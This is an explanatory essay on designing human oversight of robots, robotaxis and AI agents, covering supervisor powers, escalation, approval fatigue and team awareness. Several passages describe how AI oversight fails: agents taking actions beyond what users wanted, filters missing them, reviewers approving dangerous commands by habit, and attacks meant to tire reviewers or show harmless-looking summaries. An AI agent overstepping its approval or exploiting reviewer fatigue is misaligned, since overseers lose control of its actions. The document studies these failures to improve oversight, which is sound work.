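The four supervisors cannot check every crossing twice. Requests already fill 75 per cent of their time, so a second check that took as long as the first would bring this to 150 per cent, and the queue would never clear. Giving one request in ten a second check would fill 82.5 per cent of their time. If all four shared a queue, the average wait would rise from 23 seconds to about 41, and a robot that needed two checks would wait twice.

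Cymek recommends redundancy when one person's performance falls well short of what is needed, a miss is much worse than a false alarm, and the checkers have no competing tasks. Few of the company's decisions meet all three conditions. A second check makes more sense before reopening a street than before closing one, because wrongly reopening a street may send a dozen robots towards a fire engine, while wrongly closing one makes some groceries late.

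The colleague should give his answer before he sees hers, preferably using a source other than the camera image she used. He also needs to be free of his own queue for the minute or so the check takes. Otherwise he will be dividing his attention, much like the co-pilots with their multiplication problems.

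## Who may approve, stop or override?

If two supervisors disagree about reopening a street, someone needs the authority to decide. "Override" is too vague a word for that authority because it could mean setting the limits within which the robots act alone, advising a robot that asks for help, stopping it, or steering it by hand. A company can give these four powers to different people, and each takes different knowledge and a different amount of time to use well.

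### Four powers

Whoever sets the limits decides what every robot may do until somebody changes them. At the grocery company, this manager needs to know how the whole fleet has performed, what the law allows and how much harm a mistake could do. She usually has days to find out, but only seconds if she must close a street during a fire. Outsiders can set limits too. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that California regulators banned Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways in November 2026 after a string of incidents.

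An adviser answers one question for one robot. She needs a good view of the street and needs to know what the robot will do with her answer. She can take as long to answer as the robot can safely wait. Approving a crossing is a kind of advice if the robot still checks that it can cross safely. But approval also lets the robot exceed a limit once, so the approver should know why the limit exists.

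Stopping a robot takes less knowledge than approving or overriding its actions, because a supervisor only has to suspect that something is wrong. To stop it in time, she must be watching or receive an alarm. She also needs to know where the robot will stop, because in the wrong place it can create a new problem, such as blocking a fire engine.

Controlling a system directly takes the most skill and leaves the least time to react. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and almost nine metres at 65 mph. An operator responding to a request from a waiting car can easily tolerate the same delay.

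### What makes a power effective

A supervisor may be authorised to stop a robot and still be unable to prevent harm, such as when robot 17 is about to drive over a fire hose. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions.

- **Causal power**: she can make a difference to what happens. Her stop command has to reach the robot and work.
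- **Epistemic access**: she knows enough about the situation. She has to know that the hose is there and which command will stop the robot.
- **Self-control**: she can choose an action and carry it out. She has to be awake, attentive and free to act.
- **Fitting intentions**: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

Sterz and colleagues adopt a definition under which anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible. They therefore summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A supervisor who sees the hose and could stop the robot, but doesn't care enough to do so, is responsible for the damage and also ineffective.

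A "pseudo-option" is a control that only seems to give someone influence. Examples include a broken stop button and the authority to make decisions that the workplace routinely ignores. Time pressure can also create a pseudo-option. If a robot announces a crossing and gives its supervisor half a second to object, she doesn't have time to use her veto.

Conflicting duties can undermine an overseer's intentions. Sterz and colleagues imagine a recruiter who must prevent unfair treatment of applicants but also invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict when the only way to remedy unfairness is to invite people who look weaker. Something similar could happen at robotaxi companies. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, the company measures its remote assistants by how correct their answers are and how long they take. An assistant who takes another ten seconds to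 look at a street improves their score for correctness but worsens their score for speed.

This account is conceptual and doesn't specify how much power or knowledge is enough. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree that depends on the setting. Their definition also applies to one person at a time. If one supervisor sees the hose and only her colleague can stop robot 17, the team has knowledge and causal power, but neither person has both. The hose is safe only if the supervisor who sees it can alert her colleague before the robot reaches it.

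Job design also affects the conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and theories of work design, links self-control to stimulating tasks and autonomy, and causal power to a role in which people see their contribution as meaningful. Work that motivates people may encourage good intentions, but it can't stop someone who has a reason to do the job badly.

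### How seven companies divide the powers

Seven American developers of driverless vehicles described their remote staff in letters to Senator Markey in February and March 2026. In the table, "Not described" means a company's letter doesn't mention that power, although the company may have it.

| Company | Advice and approval | Stopping a vehicle | Moving it directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Information and advice | Not described | No |
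| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one the vehicle proposes | Not described | No |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | In limited circumstances | No |
| Nuro | Limited, structured input | Not described | No |
| Tesla | Advise, or change the path or destination | Not described | Short nudges and, as a last resort, driving at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Not described | Prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph, so far only in training |
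| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Not described | No |

Aurora gives its staff the least direct control. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares them to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. The truck acts on a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so, and its software doesn't allow anyone to steer, brake or accelerate it remotely. May Mobility's staff can approve a manoeuvre outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, but the vehicle may still reject, adjust or delay it.

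Tesla gives its staff much more power. They can move a car a short distance, reboot its systems and, as a last resort, drive it. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and its software grants access. Tesla says staff need this power because a car stuck in a bad position would otherwise have to wait for somebody to reach it. The low speed limit makes sense given the effect of delay on remote driving, but Tesla did not give the senator any delay figures.

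Waymo divides its staff by the difficulty of the work. It certifies each assistant for particular types of request and gives them access only to the matching tools. The Event Response Team, which deals with collisions and the emergency services, consists of Waymo's most experienced assistants, all based in the United States. Only this team may use the 2 mph tool, which moves a stopped car from a lane on a fast road to the shoulder. Waymo wrote that it has never used remote driving, and an independent audit in 2025 confirmed that its programme fitted the industry's definition of remote assistance. The 2 mph tool still resembles remote driving in that a person decides that the car should move, although the steering angle is fixed.

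Six of the seven letters describe stopping only as something the vehicle does by itself, for example when it loses its connection. This fits how the assistants work. Waymo's assistants don't watch particular cars, so if a car made a mistake without asking for help, a stop button would be of little use because they wouldn't know to press it.

Police officers can see the road and have legal authority to stop traffic, but their instructions only work on a driverless car if it recognises them. Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 because they had trouble with closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct the traffic. Hogan reports that one car had tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock.

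### The school bus in Austin

A human assistant who is only allowed to advise a self-driving car can still cause it to break the law, as an incident in Austin, Texas, showed. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident.

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first, and three human drivers then passed the bus.

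The Waymo car sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human driver passed the bus before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus illegally, five of them with human drivers, and none crashed.

The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Its account doesn't explain why the assistant answered "No" or what the assistant could see. The assistant may have had a poor camera image, answered too quickly, or been misled by the sight of other cars driving past.

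This was one of many such incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools recorded six more. Waymo said that in November 2025 it had finished updating its software to correct the problem, but most of the incidents happened after that. In November 2026, the federal road safety regulator began examining whether the update had worked. It is unclear how many of the incidents involved a wrong answer from an assistant.

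### Can a vehicle reject bad advice?

All seven companies assured Senator Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. Waymo wrote that its cars refuse unsafe path suggestions and that it checks this in every software release. In one example it gave, a car delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path. Zoox wrote that its robotaxis would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality.

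The assurance is much more convincing when the car can check the advice. It can compare a suggested path with its sensor data, for example, and wait if a cyclist is in the way. But in the Austin case, the assistant supplied a fact about the bus, and the car could have rejected it only by relying on its own uncertain reading. In practice, the assistant's "No" gave the car permission to go, even though the role was nominally advisory.

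The car might still have braked if a child had stepped in front of it, since Waymo's cars avoid collisions without help from assistants and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that this ability failed. But drivers have to stop for school buses because a child may appear too late for anyone to brake, and a car that relies on avoiding collisions loses the margin that the law provides.

The senator's office is less convincing when it asks whether a slow connection or the lack of an American driving licence contributed. The typical one-way delay from Waymo's American centres is about 150 milliseconds, but several cars passed the bus between the car's stop and the assistant's answer. The assistant was in Michigan, not the Philippines, where about half of Waymo's assistants work and need only a local licence, and the five human drivers who passed the bus were presumably licensed too.

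A better remedy would be to treat the two possible answers differently. If an assistant confirms that a school bus is signalling, the car can accept this immediately, because a mistake would cause only a short wait. If the assistant denies it, the car could stay where it is until it has more evidence, such as a second person's answer or a clear view of folded stop arms. By the same reasoning, the grocery company could double-check the reopening of a street but not the closing. These extra checks again mean more waiting and more work for the team.

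### Supervisors' powers in law

Since July 2021, German road traffic law has required a driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres. When the vehicle can't continue within its limits, it proposes a manoeuvre, which the supervisor may approve after assessing it with data from the vehicle. She must also deactivate the vehicle promptly when it signals the need, and contact the passengers if it has entered its fallback state. A 2022 ordinance added qualification requirements for the supervisor, including a technical education.

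The German law thus gives one role the power to approve and to stop, and leaves the driving to the vehicle. It also makes the companies' assurance a legal requirement, because the vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and enter its fallback state if the manoeuvre would endanger anyone. This check might not have prevented the Austin incident, since a car that wrongly classifies a bus as not signalling, and detects nobody in the road, may assess driving past as safe.

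The United States has proposed splitting responsibility for drones between two people. Under rules the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed in August 2025, companies whose drones fly beyond the operator's sight would need a certificate for riskier operations, such as those with larger aircraft or fleets. According to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*, each certified company would have a flight coordinator and an operations supervisor with overall responsibility for safety and security. The coordinator would oversee flights directly and intervene when necessary, according to Railway Age's *FAA, TSA Eye 'Beyond Visual Line of Sight' Drone Operations Rule*. Neither person would need a pilot's certificate.

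These roles are not yet law, and the final rule may differ from the proposal. On 3 December, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the final rule had been under federal review since 10 July 2026 and was due by 7 December.

The EU's AI Act defines what supervisors of high-risk systems must be able to do, but it doesn't create a named post. Article 14(4) requires the provider to supply the system in a form that lets supervisors understand its abilities and limits, notice abnormal behaviour, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and halt the system safely. Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

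The obligations cover uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The EU has postponed them, along with the rule on two-person verification, to 2 December 2027. The Act mostly leaves cars and aircraft to other legislation, so a robotaxi company can't rely on it to define its supervisors' powers.

Articles 14(4) and 26(2) cover causal power and epistemic access well. They deal less directly with self-control, and neither mentions intentions. An employer could train a supervisor thoroughly and give her every power the two articles list, including a stop button and full authority to press it. If the employer then rewarded her only for the number of cases she processed, she would have a good reason not to use those powers.

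### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator often takes the blame when an automated system fails, even with little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's "moral crumple zone" is a person who absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Her main cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

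Coverage of the Austin incident gives her argument some support. In March, School Bus Fleet (2026), a trade magazine, reported that a remote assistance error had allowed the car to pass the bus. A later article in the magazine stated that the NTSB had "determined" that a human safety operator failed to intervene. The NTSB had determined no cause, and the car was empty. The person the article described as a safety operator had answered one question from over a thousand miles away and had no power to take over the car.

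The real assistant had some power, since the car acted on their wrong answer. But they did not design the question, decide how much evidence to show or choose to let one answer determine what the car did. Waymo wrote that it immediately withdraws an assistant's certification after a mistake and requires more training. That may be a sensible precaution, but retraining one person does not fix a badly designed question.

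The fatal Uber crash in Tempe is a harder test. The operator had causal power, because she sat behind the wheel and could have braked, but she was looking at her phone. In 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation. A prosecutor had decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Elish's argument fits the outcome, since the operator bore all the criminal responsibility for a failure to which the company had contributed, but she had more control than the argument assumes.

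Sterz and colleagues offer one way to judge her position. They argue that oversight fails if the job is so dull that a normal person can't help losing concentration, because that person lacks the self-control oversight requires. A company that gives someone such a job shares responsibility for what follows. But picking up a phone during a quiet drive is a choice, unlike drifting off, and the dullness of the job doesn't fully excuse it.

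Official investigators have looked beyond the operator more readily than Elish's argument might suggest. The NTSB criticised Uber's management as well as the operator in Tempe, and the regulator examining the school bus incidents is questioning Waymo's software. Elish's cases show how the wrong person can be blamed, but they are a handful of accidents chosen to illustrate that pattern, so they can't establish how common it is.

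Supervisors may also feel less responsible when they lack real control. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker connection between themselves and a drone crash than participants with a choice. The experiment covered only how people judged themselves, so an employer, a court or a newspaper might not judge them as leniently.

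### The case for one accountable person

Making one person accountable helps prevent social loafing. If the whole team shares responsibility so that no individual becomes a scapegoat, each of the four supervisors may assume that a colleague is checking when a closed street can reopen. A single accountable person also gives the fire brigade someone to call and settles disagreements that would otherwise leave a robot waiting.

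Making one person accountable is fair only if her responsibility matches her powers. The grocery company could make the shift leader accountable for reopening streets if she can see the evidence, refuse to reopen a street, and take a supervisor off the queue to help her check. The managers who set staffing levels for each shift should answer for the delays and mistakes that understaffing causes. This fits Sterz and colleagues' account, in which a supervisor and the organisation that uses the system can both be responsible for the same risk.

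Accountability can also discourage people from using their powers. Sterz and colleagues warn that supervisors who have to write a report whenever they override a system may leave a wrong output alone if they can't easily justify the change. If the grocery company asks for an explanation only when somebody stops a robot, doing nothing becomes easier. The company could instead log the stop automatically and ask for a written reason only before the robot restarts.

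On an ordinary shift, all four supervisors could approve crossings for single robots, and any of them could stop a robot or halt the fleet without permission. Only supervisors with recent practice could steer a robot by hand. Only the shift leader could reopen a street or restart the fleet, and she would need a named deputy to cover her breaks. A manager outside the control room would decide on permanent changes to the limits, with time to study them and without the pressure of late grocery deliveries.

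## When should an agent ask for help?

The shift leader can decide whether to reopen a street only if the question reaches her in time. The question usually comes from a robot and passes through another supervisor first, and each step can delay it or leave out information.

### The path of a request

If robot 17 reaches a barrier, the rule on closed roads triggers a request for help. The robot could also ask when it is in doubt, such as when it can't tell whether a sign applies to it, or when it has failed repeatedly, such as after three attempts to get round a skip. A useful request to the control room includes the camera image, the proposed action, how long the robot can safely wait and what it will do if nobody answers.

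The first supervisor to take the case either answers it or escalates it with what she has found so far. In this example, she escalates it to the shift leader, who phones the fire brigade and keeps the street closed. The shift leader's decision goes back to the robot and should state which robots it covers and when it expires. If an approval arrives four minutes late, the street may have changed, so a robot must check the road again before it moves.

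Some requests need a yes or no, while others need a person to change the plan. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building AI agents, has a separate option for each, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). "User confirmation" lets a person approve a proposed action, while "return of control" lets them change its details or add information before it runs. If a robot can only ask for approval to cross a road, a person can't tell it to cross but use the left pavement.

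AI agents also stop to ask for things other than permission. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, analyses how people use its programming agent, Claude Code. The agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), and only 11 per cent of stops were to get approval or confirmation. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that it can recognise its own uncertainty to some extent. However, an AI model classified the reasons for stopping, and Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

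### Approval, veto or later review

Besides waiting for approval or allowing time for a veto, an agent can act first and leave a record for review. The best choice depends on whether the company can undo the action and how much time there is to decide. For the delivery robots, it might look like this:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Time to decide | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
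| Take a longer route round roadworks | Yes | Seconds | Act, then review |
| Return to the depot with undelivered groceries | Mostly, but the delivery will be late | A few minutes | Veto |
| Cross a closed road | Not if the robot damages a fire hose | As long as the robot can wait | Approval |
| Brake for a child | No need | A fraction of a second | Act without asking |

A company should count a veto as supervision only when somebody is free to use it in time. Reviewing actions afterward works best when the system stores what it needs to undo a mistake. In Claude Code's "auto mode", software checks risky actions instead of asking the user about each one, and the agent can edit files within a project without any check. Programmers keep earlier versions of these files, so they can see and reverse the changes, but they still have to look before other work builds on a mistake.

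In Anthropic's sample of actions from its wider business customers, only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Agents that needed approval only for irreversible actions would rarely have to ask, but a reversible action can also do harm before anyone reverses it. For example, a robot that blocks a hospital entrance can move away, but only after delaying the ambulance behind it.

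### A filter in front of the reviewer

More requests for approval do not always make a system safer, because each one uses some of the reviewer's attention. Suppose a company's agents send 300 requests a day, three of which would cause harm. The reviewer, tired from answering so many, catches 60 per cent of the harmful ones, or 1.8 a day on average.

The company then adds a filter that approves routine-looking requests and sends the reviewer only 30, a tenth as many as before. On average, these include 2.7 of the harmful requests. The reviewer is less tired and catches 90 per cent of the harmful requests she sees, or about 2.4. She stops more harmful requests than before, but nobody reviews the 0.3 that the filter approves on average.

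The result changes if the filter misses more, or if the reviewer is no more careful than before:

| Share of harmful requests the filter misses | Harmful requests it passes on | Reviewer catches 90% | Reviewer still catches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 33% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

With a fresher reviewer, the filter helps only if it misses less than a third of the harmful requests. If she still catches only 60 per cent, any filter that misses some harmful requests makes things worse. With the original filter, she has to catch at least 67 per cent for the company to be no worse off.

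She will probably improve, because she has less to read and about one request in 11 is now harmful instead of one in 100. In the vigilance experiments, people were especially reluctant to report a target when targets were rare. The table may also underrate the filter, because the tired reviewer might have missed the same harmful requests that the filter classifies as routine.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modelling a reviewer who gets tired. In the model, the safest policy escalates fewer actions than it could, and more oversight can make the outcome worse. The study used real data on agents' actions but only simulated the fatigue, so a company can't use it to work out how many requests its own staff can handle.

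### How often should a system prompt its supervisor?

*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) describes an experiment that varied the number of prompts. Each participant supervised a group of simulated drones and other unmanned vehicles that searched for, tracked and destroyed targets. The vehicles divided tasks among themselves, and planning software suggested changes to the overall task list.

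The software could produce a new plan within seconds, but the researchers limited prompts to one every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. When the software rated a new plan better than the current one, a button turned green and an alert sounded. The participant could accept, reject or try to change the plan, and could ask for a new one at any time.

In *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Clare (2010) found that frequent replanning raised workload and worsened performance. About 35 per cent of participants were frustrated with the software, and one complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do". People who usually followed the software's prompts to replan performed better and had a lower workload than those who ignored them and replanned on their own schedule. Following the prompts may not have caused this difference, because people with video game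 experience were also more likely to cooperate with the software.

In a follow-up study, *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), 29 people could choose how often the software prompted them. Each person did three 15-minute sessions, which started with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. They could change the interval to anything from one second to six minutes, or turn the prompts off.

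People used this control in 54 of the 87 sessions, but the starting interval still influenced them. The median of their average intervals was 30 seconds in sessions that started at 30, and 93 seconds in those that started at 120. They found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time when they started at 30 seconds, and destroyed the most hostile targets when they started at 45.

It is unclear why the 30-second start was worse. People were about equally busy, and looked at new plans about equally often, at every starting interval. The extra interruptions may have hurt performance, but the intervals people actually chose did not correlate with how well they performed. The sessions also used different scenarios, though the researchers considered them similar in difficulty. Together, the two experiments are good evidence against very frequent prompts, but they don't show that 45 seconds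 is the right interval for other work.

Too few prompts can leave supervisors distracted. In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) used a similar simulation to study long missions with little to do. Participants spent most of their time distracted, although their performance did not necessarily fall. They also kept themselves much busier than the mission required.

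What an agent asks about matters as well as when it asks. Cummings, How and colleagues found in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* that human guidance improved the performance of a planner for unmanned vehicles by up to 50 per cent, but made no significant difference to tasks that needed fast, precise calculation. A delivery robot should therefore ask what a police officer's gesture means, but not which of two open routes is 40 metres shorter.

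### How people approve the actions of AI agents

Before auto mode, Claude Code by default asked the user's permission to run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, while Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the figure as 97 per cent. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these figures alone don't prove that users were careless. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent showed them for approval. They may have read the plans more carefully, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with than a single command.

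An experiment by Anthropic gives stronger evidence of careless approval. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6 per cent of these commands, while auto mode's filter blocked 89 per cent. Testers rejected about 17 per cent early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

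The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a supervisor whose mistake could delete her employer's data. Anthropic also sells the product and published the results to justify making auto mode the default. The 13.6 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of what a trained team would catch. The decline over a session should worry a control room more, because the artificial setting explains it less easily.

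If the testers had checked every command in addition to the filter, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The filter missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught just six of those.

The filter did less well in an earlier test on real cases. Anthropic collected 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the filter missed 17 per cent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. The filter blocked only 0.4 per cent of actions in ordinary use. In the invented example, if the filter missed 17 per cent, the fresher reviewer would catch 2.2 harmful requests a day, still more than the tired reviewer's 1.8.

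In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user's request to "clean up" proposed changes does not give the agent permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Auto mode also differs from the invented filter in that it blocks a risky action and tells the agent to look for a safer way. It returns to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A grocery robot could similarly try another street before asking for help, and a limit on failed attempts would stop it from wandering indefinitely.

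People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 per cent. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5 per cent among people with around ten sessions.

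Anthropic infers that experienced users approve fewer steps in advance but watch the work and step in when necessary. That is plausible, but the number of interruptions is a weak measure of safety. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent of interruptions), and another 17 per cent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

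### Approval fatigue

People who see too many approval prompts stop paying close attention to them, a problem known as approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the harm goes further, because "oversight degrades the overseer". It is a position paper that draws on other people's studies and reports no new experiment.

They argue that the user begins to approve the agent's steps by habit because she has her own task to finish and the steps arrive faster than she can properly read them. As the agent does more of the work, she gets less practice and becomes worse at judging that work, much as Bainbridge described in process plants. If developers then treat her approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them, they may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careless approval even more likely.

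The evidence is uneven. Anthropic's testers support the claim about habit, and older research on automation supports the claim about fading skills. But some of the evidence on AI comes from users' own accounts and a brain-activity study of people writing essays, a very different task from supervising an agent. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop only as a potential one.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise as a longer plan unfolds. Anthropic's February study gives the objection some support, since experienced users changed how they supervised. But the testers who saw more prompts became less careful, so adapting can also make supervision worse.

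Mitchell and colleagues recommend that agents finish a logical unit of work, then show all the changes together, and that they stop for explicit verification before a consequential step. Software can check things that need no judgement. For important decisions, the reviewer can record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation.

They also suggest planting known errors to test whether reviewers notice them. Bainbridge expected fake failures to cause distrust, so a company should at least tell its staff that it runs such tests to limit this. Anthropic's experiment shows a safe way to run them. It changed only the text of a prompt, so approving the prompt could not run the dangerous command.

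Attackers can also exploit approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. Limiting how many requests one agent can send would help, provided the agent stops at the limit instead of acting without approval.

### Agreeing plans in advance

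A supervisor can avoid repeated requests for help by agreeing beforehand what an agent will do in a familiar situation. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman developed this idea as a form of delegation. In Miller's Playbook system, as Clare describes it, designers identified tasks that unmanned vehicles often perform and grouped them into templates called "plays", from which the operator chose. The DARPA commander who directed more than 100 vehicles gave instructions in much the same way.

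The grocery company could write a play for the Thursday street market. Robots would avoid the main street from seven until two, use either of two side streets at a lower speed, and ask for help only if both were blocked. The supervisor could make this decision on Wednesday, with time to think, instead of answering dozens of requests on Thursday. The play would need an expiry date, because the market might move.

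Clare considers ready-made plays too limiting for complex missions that change unpredictably, so he tested a planner whose goals people could change during the mission. The 30 participants rated their performance and confidence highest when they could choose several goals at once, but being able to do so made no significant difference to their overall performance or workload. When they could choose only one goal, they did better on some individual goals but also broke some rules, for example by destroying a target without permission, so a play needs limits as well as a goal.

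Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. The delivery robot's software should keep the robot on the side streets and at the lower speed, and make it ask again if it needs to leave the plan.

### When nobody answers

An agent needs a fallback state for when nobody answers its request for approval. In the drone simulations, the vehicles carried on with the last approved plan, and could do so even if they lost contact with the operator. They could not fire a weapon without approval, so they held fire if nobody answered. When Claude Code runs without a screen where it can ask a person, the process ends after repeated blocks. If a person has a veto instead, the action goes ahead when nobody responds, so the company must be willing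 to accept that action without any supervision.

The fallback state determines how quickly the team must promise to answer. Take the four supervisors who share 40 robots and spend 75 per cent of their time on requests. In the queue model, the share of requests that wait longer than t seconds before anyone takes them is

0.51 × e^(−t/45)

If a robot can wait safely at the kerb for five minutes, about one request in 1,500 is not answered in time. If it has stopped on a tram line and can wait for only 30 seconds, about one in four is not. The company would need seven supervisors instead of four to bring that share below one in 100.

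These figures don't cover surges like the one in the San Francisco power cut, when waits were much longer and stopped robotaxis held up emergency crews.

All the steps in the escalation path together have to fit within the safe waiting time. If a request waits 20 seconds for the robot's usual supervisor, 20 for a colleague and another 20 for the shift leader, a minute passes before anyone starts to think about the answer. A robot can safely wait that long at the kerb, but not on a tram line. Programming the robots to check that the far side is clear before they cross the tracks would probably cost less than adding three supervisors to every shift.

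## How does the team keep track of what is happening?

Each person who takes over a case has to find out what the others already know. If a supervisor escalates robot 17's request without saying what she has checked, the shift leader must start again from the camera image while the robot waits.

To avoid this, supervisors need to know about both the robots and each other's work. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), people who oversee an AI system need to know its status, its current and likely future performance, and what information it has. A supervisor who doesn't know that robot 17's map lacks a new road closure will wrongly expect the robot to avoid the street. She also needs to know what her colleagues are doing, such as whether someone is already on the phone to the fire brigade. And she needs to know who has taken which request, or two people may answer one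 while nobody answers the next.

### Where awareness has to be

Researchers disagree about who or what must hold this knowledge. Endsley argues that each team member must have the knowledge their own duties require. *The Effects of Task Load and Shared Displays on Team Situation Awareness* (Bolstad and Endsley, 1999) lists what a team needs to achieve this. Its members must know which facts to share, have a way to share them, interpret them the same way, and have habits that expose mistakes, such as questioning one another's assumptions.

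Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and others argue that awareness belongs to the whole system of people and equipment. *Is it really better to share?*, by Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, describes it as distributed among team members whose awareness differs but should be compatible. In this account, a closure recorded on the fleet's map is part of the system's awareness even when no supervisor is thinking about it.

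The two accounts are fairly close, because Endsley doesn't expect everyone to know everything. They differ more clearly in how they explain failures. Suppose the closure is on the map, but the supervisor approving crossings hasn't seen it and sends a robot into the street. In Endsley's account, the team lacked awareness because the supervisor didn't know something her job required her to know. In the distributed account, the link between the map and the supervisor failed. The second explanation is more useful to a designer, who can make the software show the closure beside the crossing request. But the supervisor's own knowledge still matters in an emergency, because the map can't decide to stop a robot.

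Endsley's account suggests that display designers should identify the facts two people both need for their duties and show those facts to both. The distributed account suggests giving people different views and making sure that information reaches whoever needs it in time. Neither account supports showing everyone everything, so an experiment in which teams with identical screens perform badly can't settle the dispute.

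Stanton, Salmon and Walker (2015), in *Let the Reader Decide*, called their account a new paradigm and wrote that a growing number of studies favoured it. A later review, *State-Of-Science* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2017), was more cautious, concluding that no single approach fits every problem and that researchers should choose a model of individuals, teams or systems to suit theirs.

### How to measure it

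Endsley's best-known method is to freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask people about the situation. Someone supervising robots might have to say which robots have stopped, why, and which will reach the barrier next. Researchers then compare the answers with the simulation's record. To test a team, they can ask each member about the facts they need for their own duties.

Pausing a simulation, blanking the screen and asking a supervisor what is happening can reveal, before anything goes wrong, that she has lost track. But this doesn't measure whether she knows where to look for information, since she can't consult the screen. A company also can't pause a live control room while robots are crossing roads.

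Salmon and colleagues use propositional networks, which are diagrams of the facts and ideas in use and the links between them. Researchers can mark which person or device uses each fact, then look for facts that never reached the people who needed them. A network shows how information is spread across the team, but someone still has to judge whether the team had enough.

A third approach tests how the team responds to a surprise. *Measuring team situation awareness in decentralized command and control environments* (Gorman, Cooke and Winner, 2006) questions whether every member has to notice a change independently, and treats team awareness as something that happens when people interact. Researchers therefore introduce an unexpected event, such as a fault in a communication channel, and record whether the right people notice it, tell one another and correct the problem in time. It counts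 against the team if all four supervisors stop work to discuss a barrier that two could deal with.

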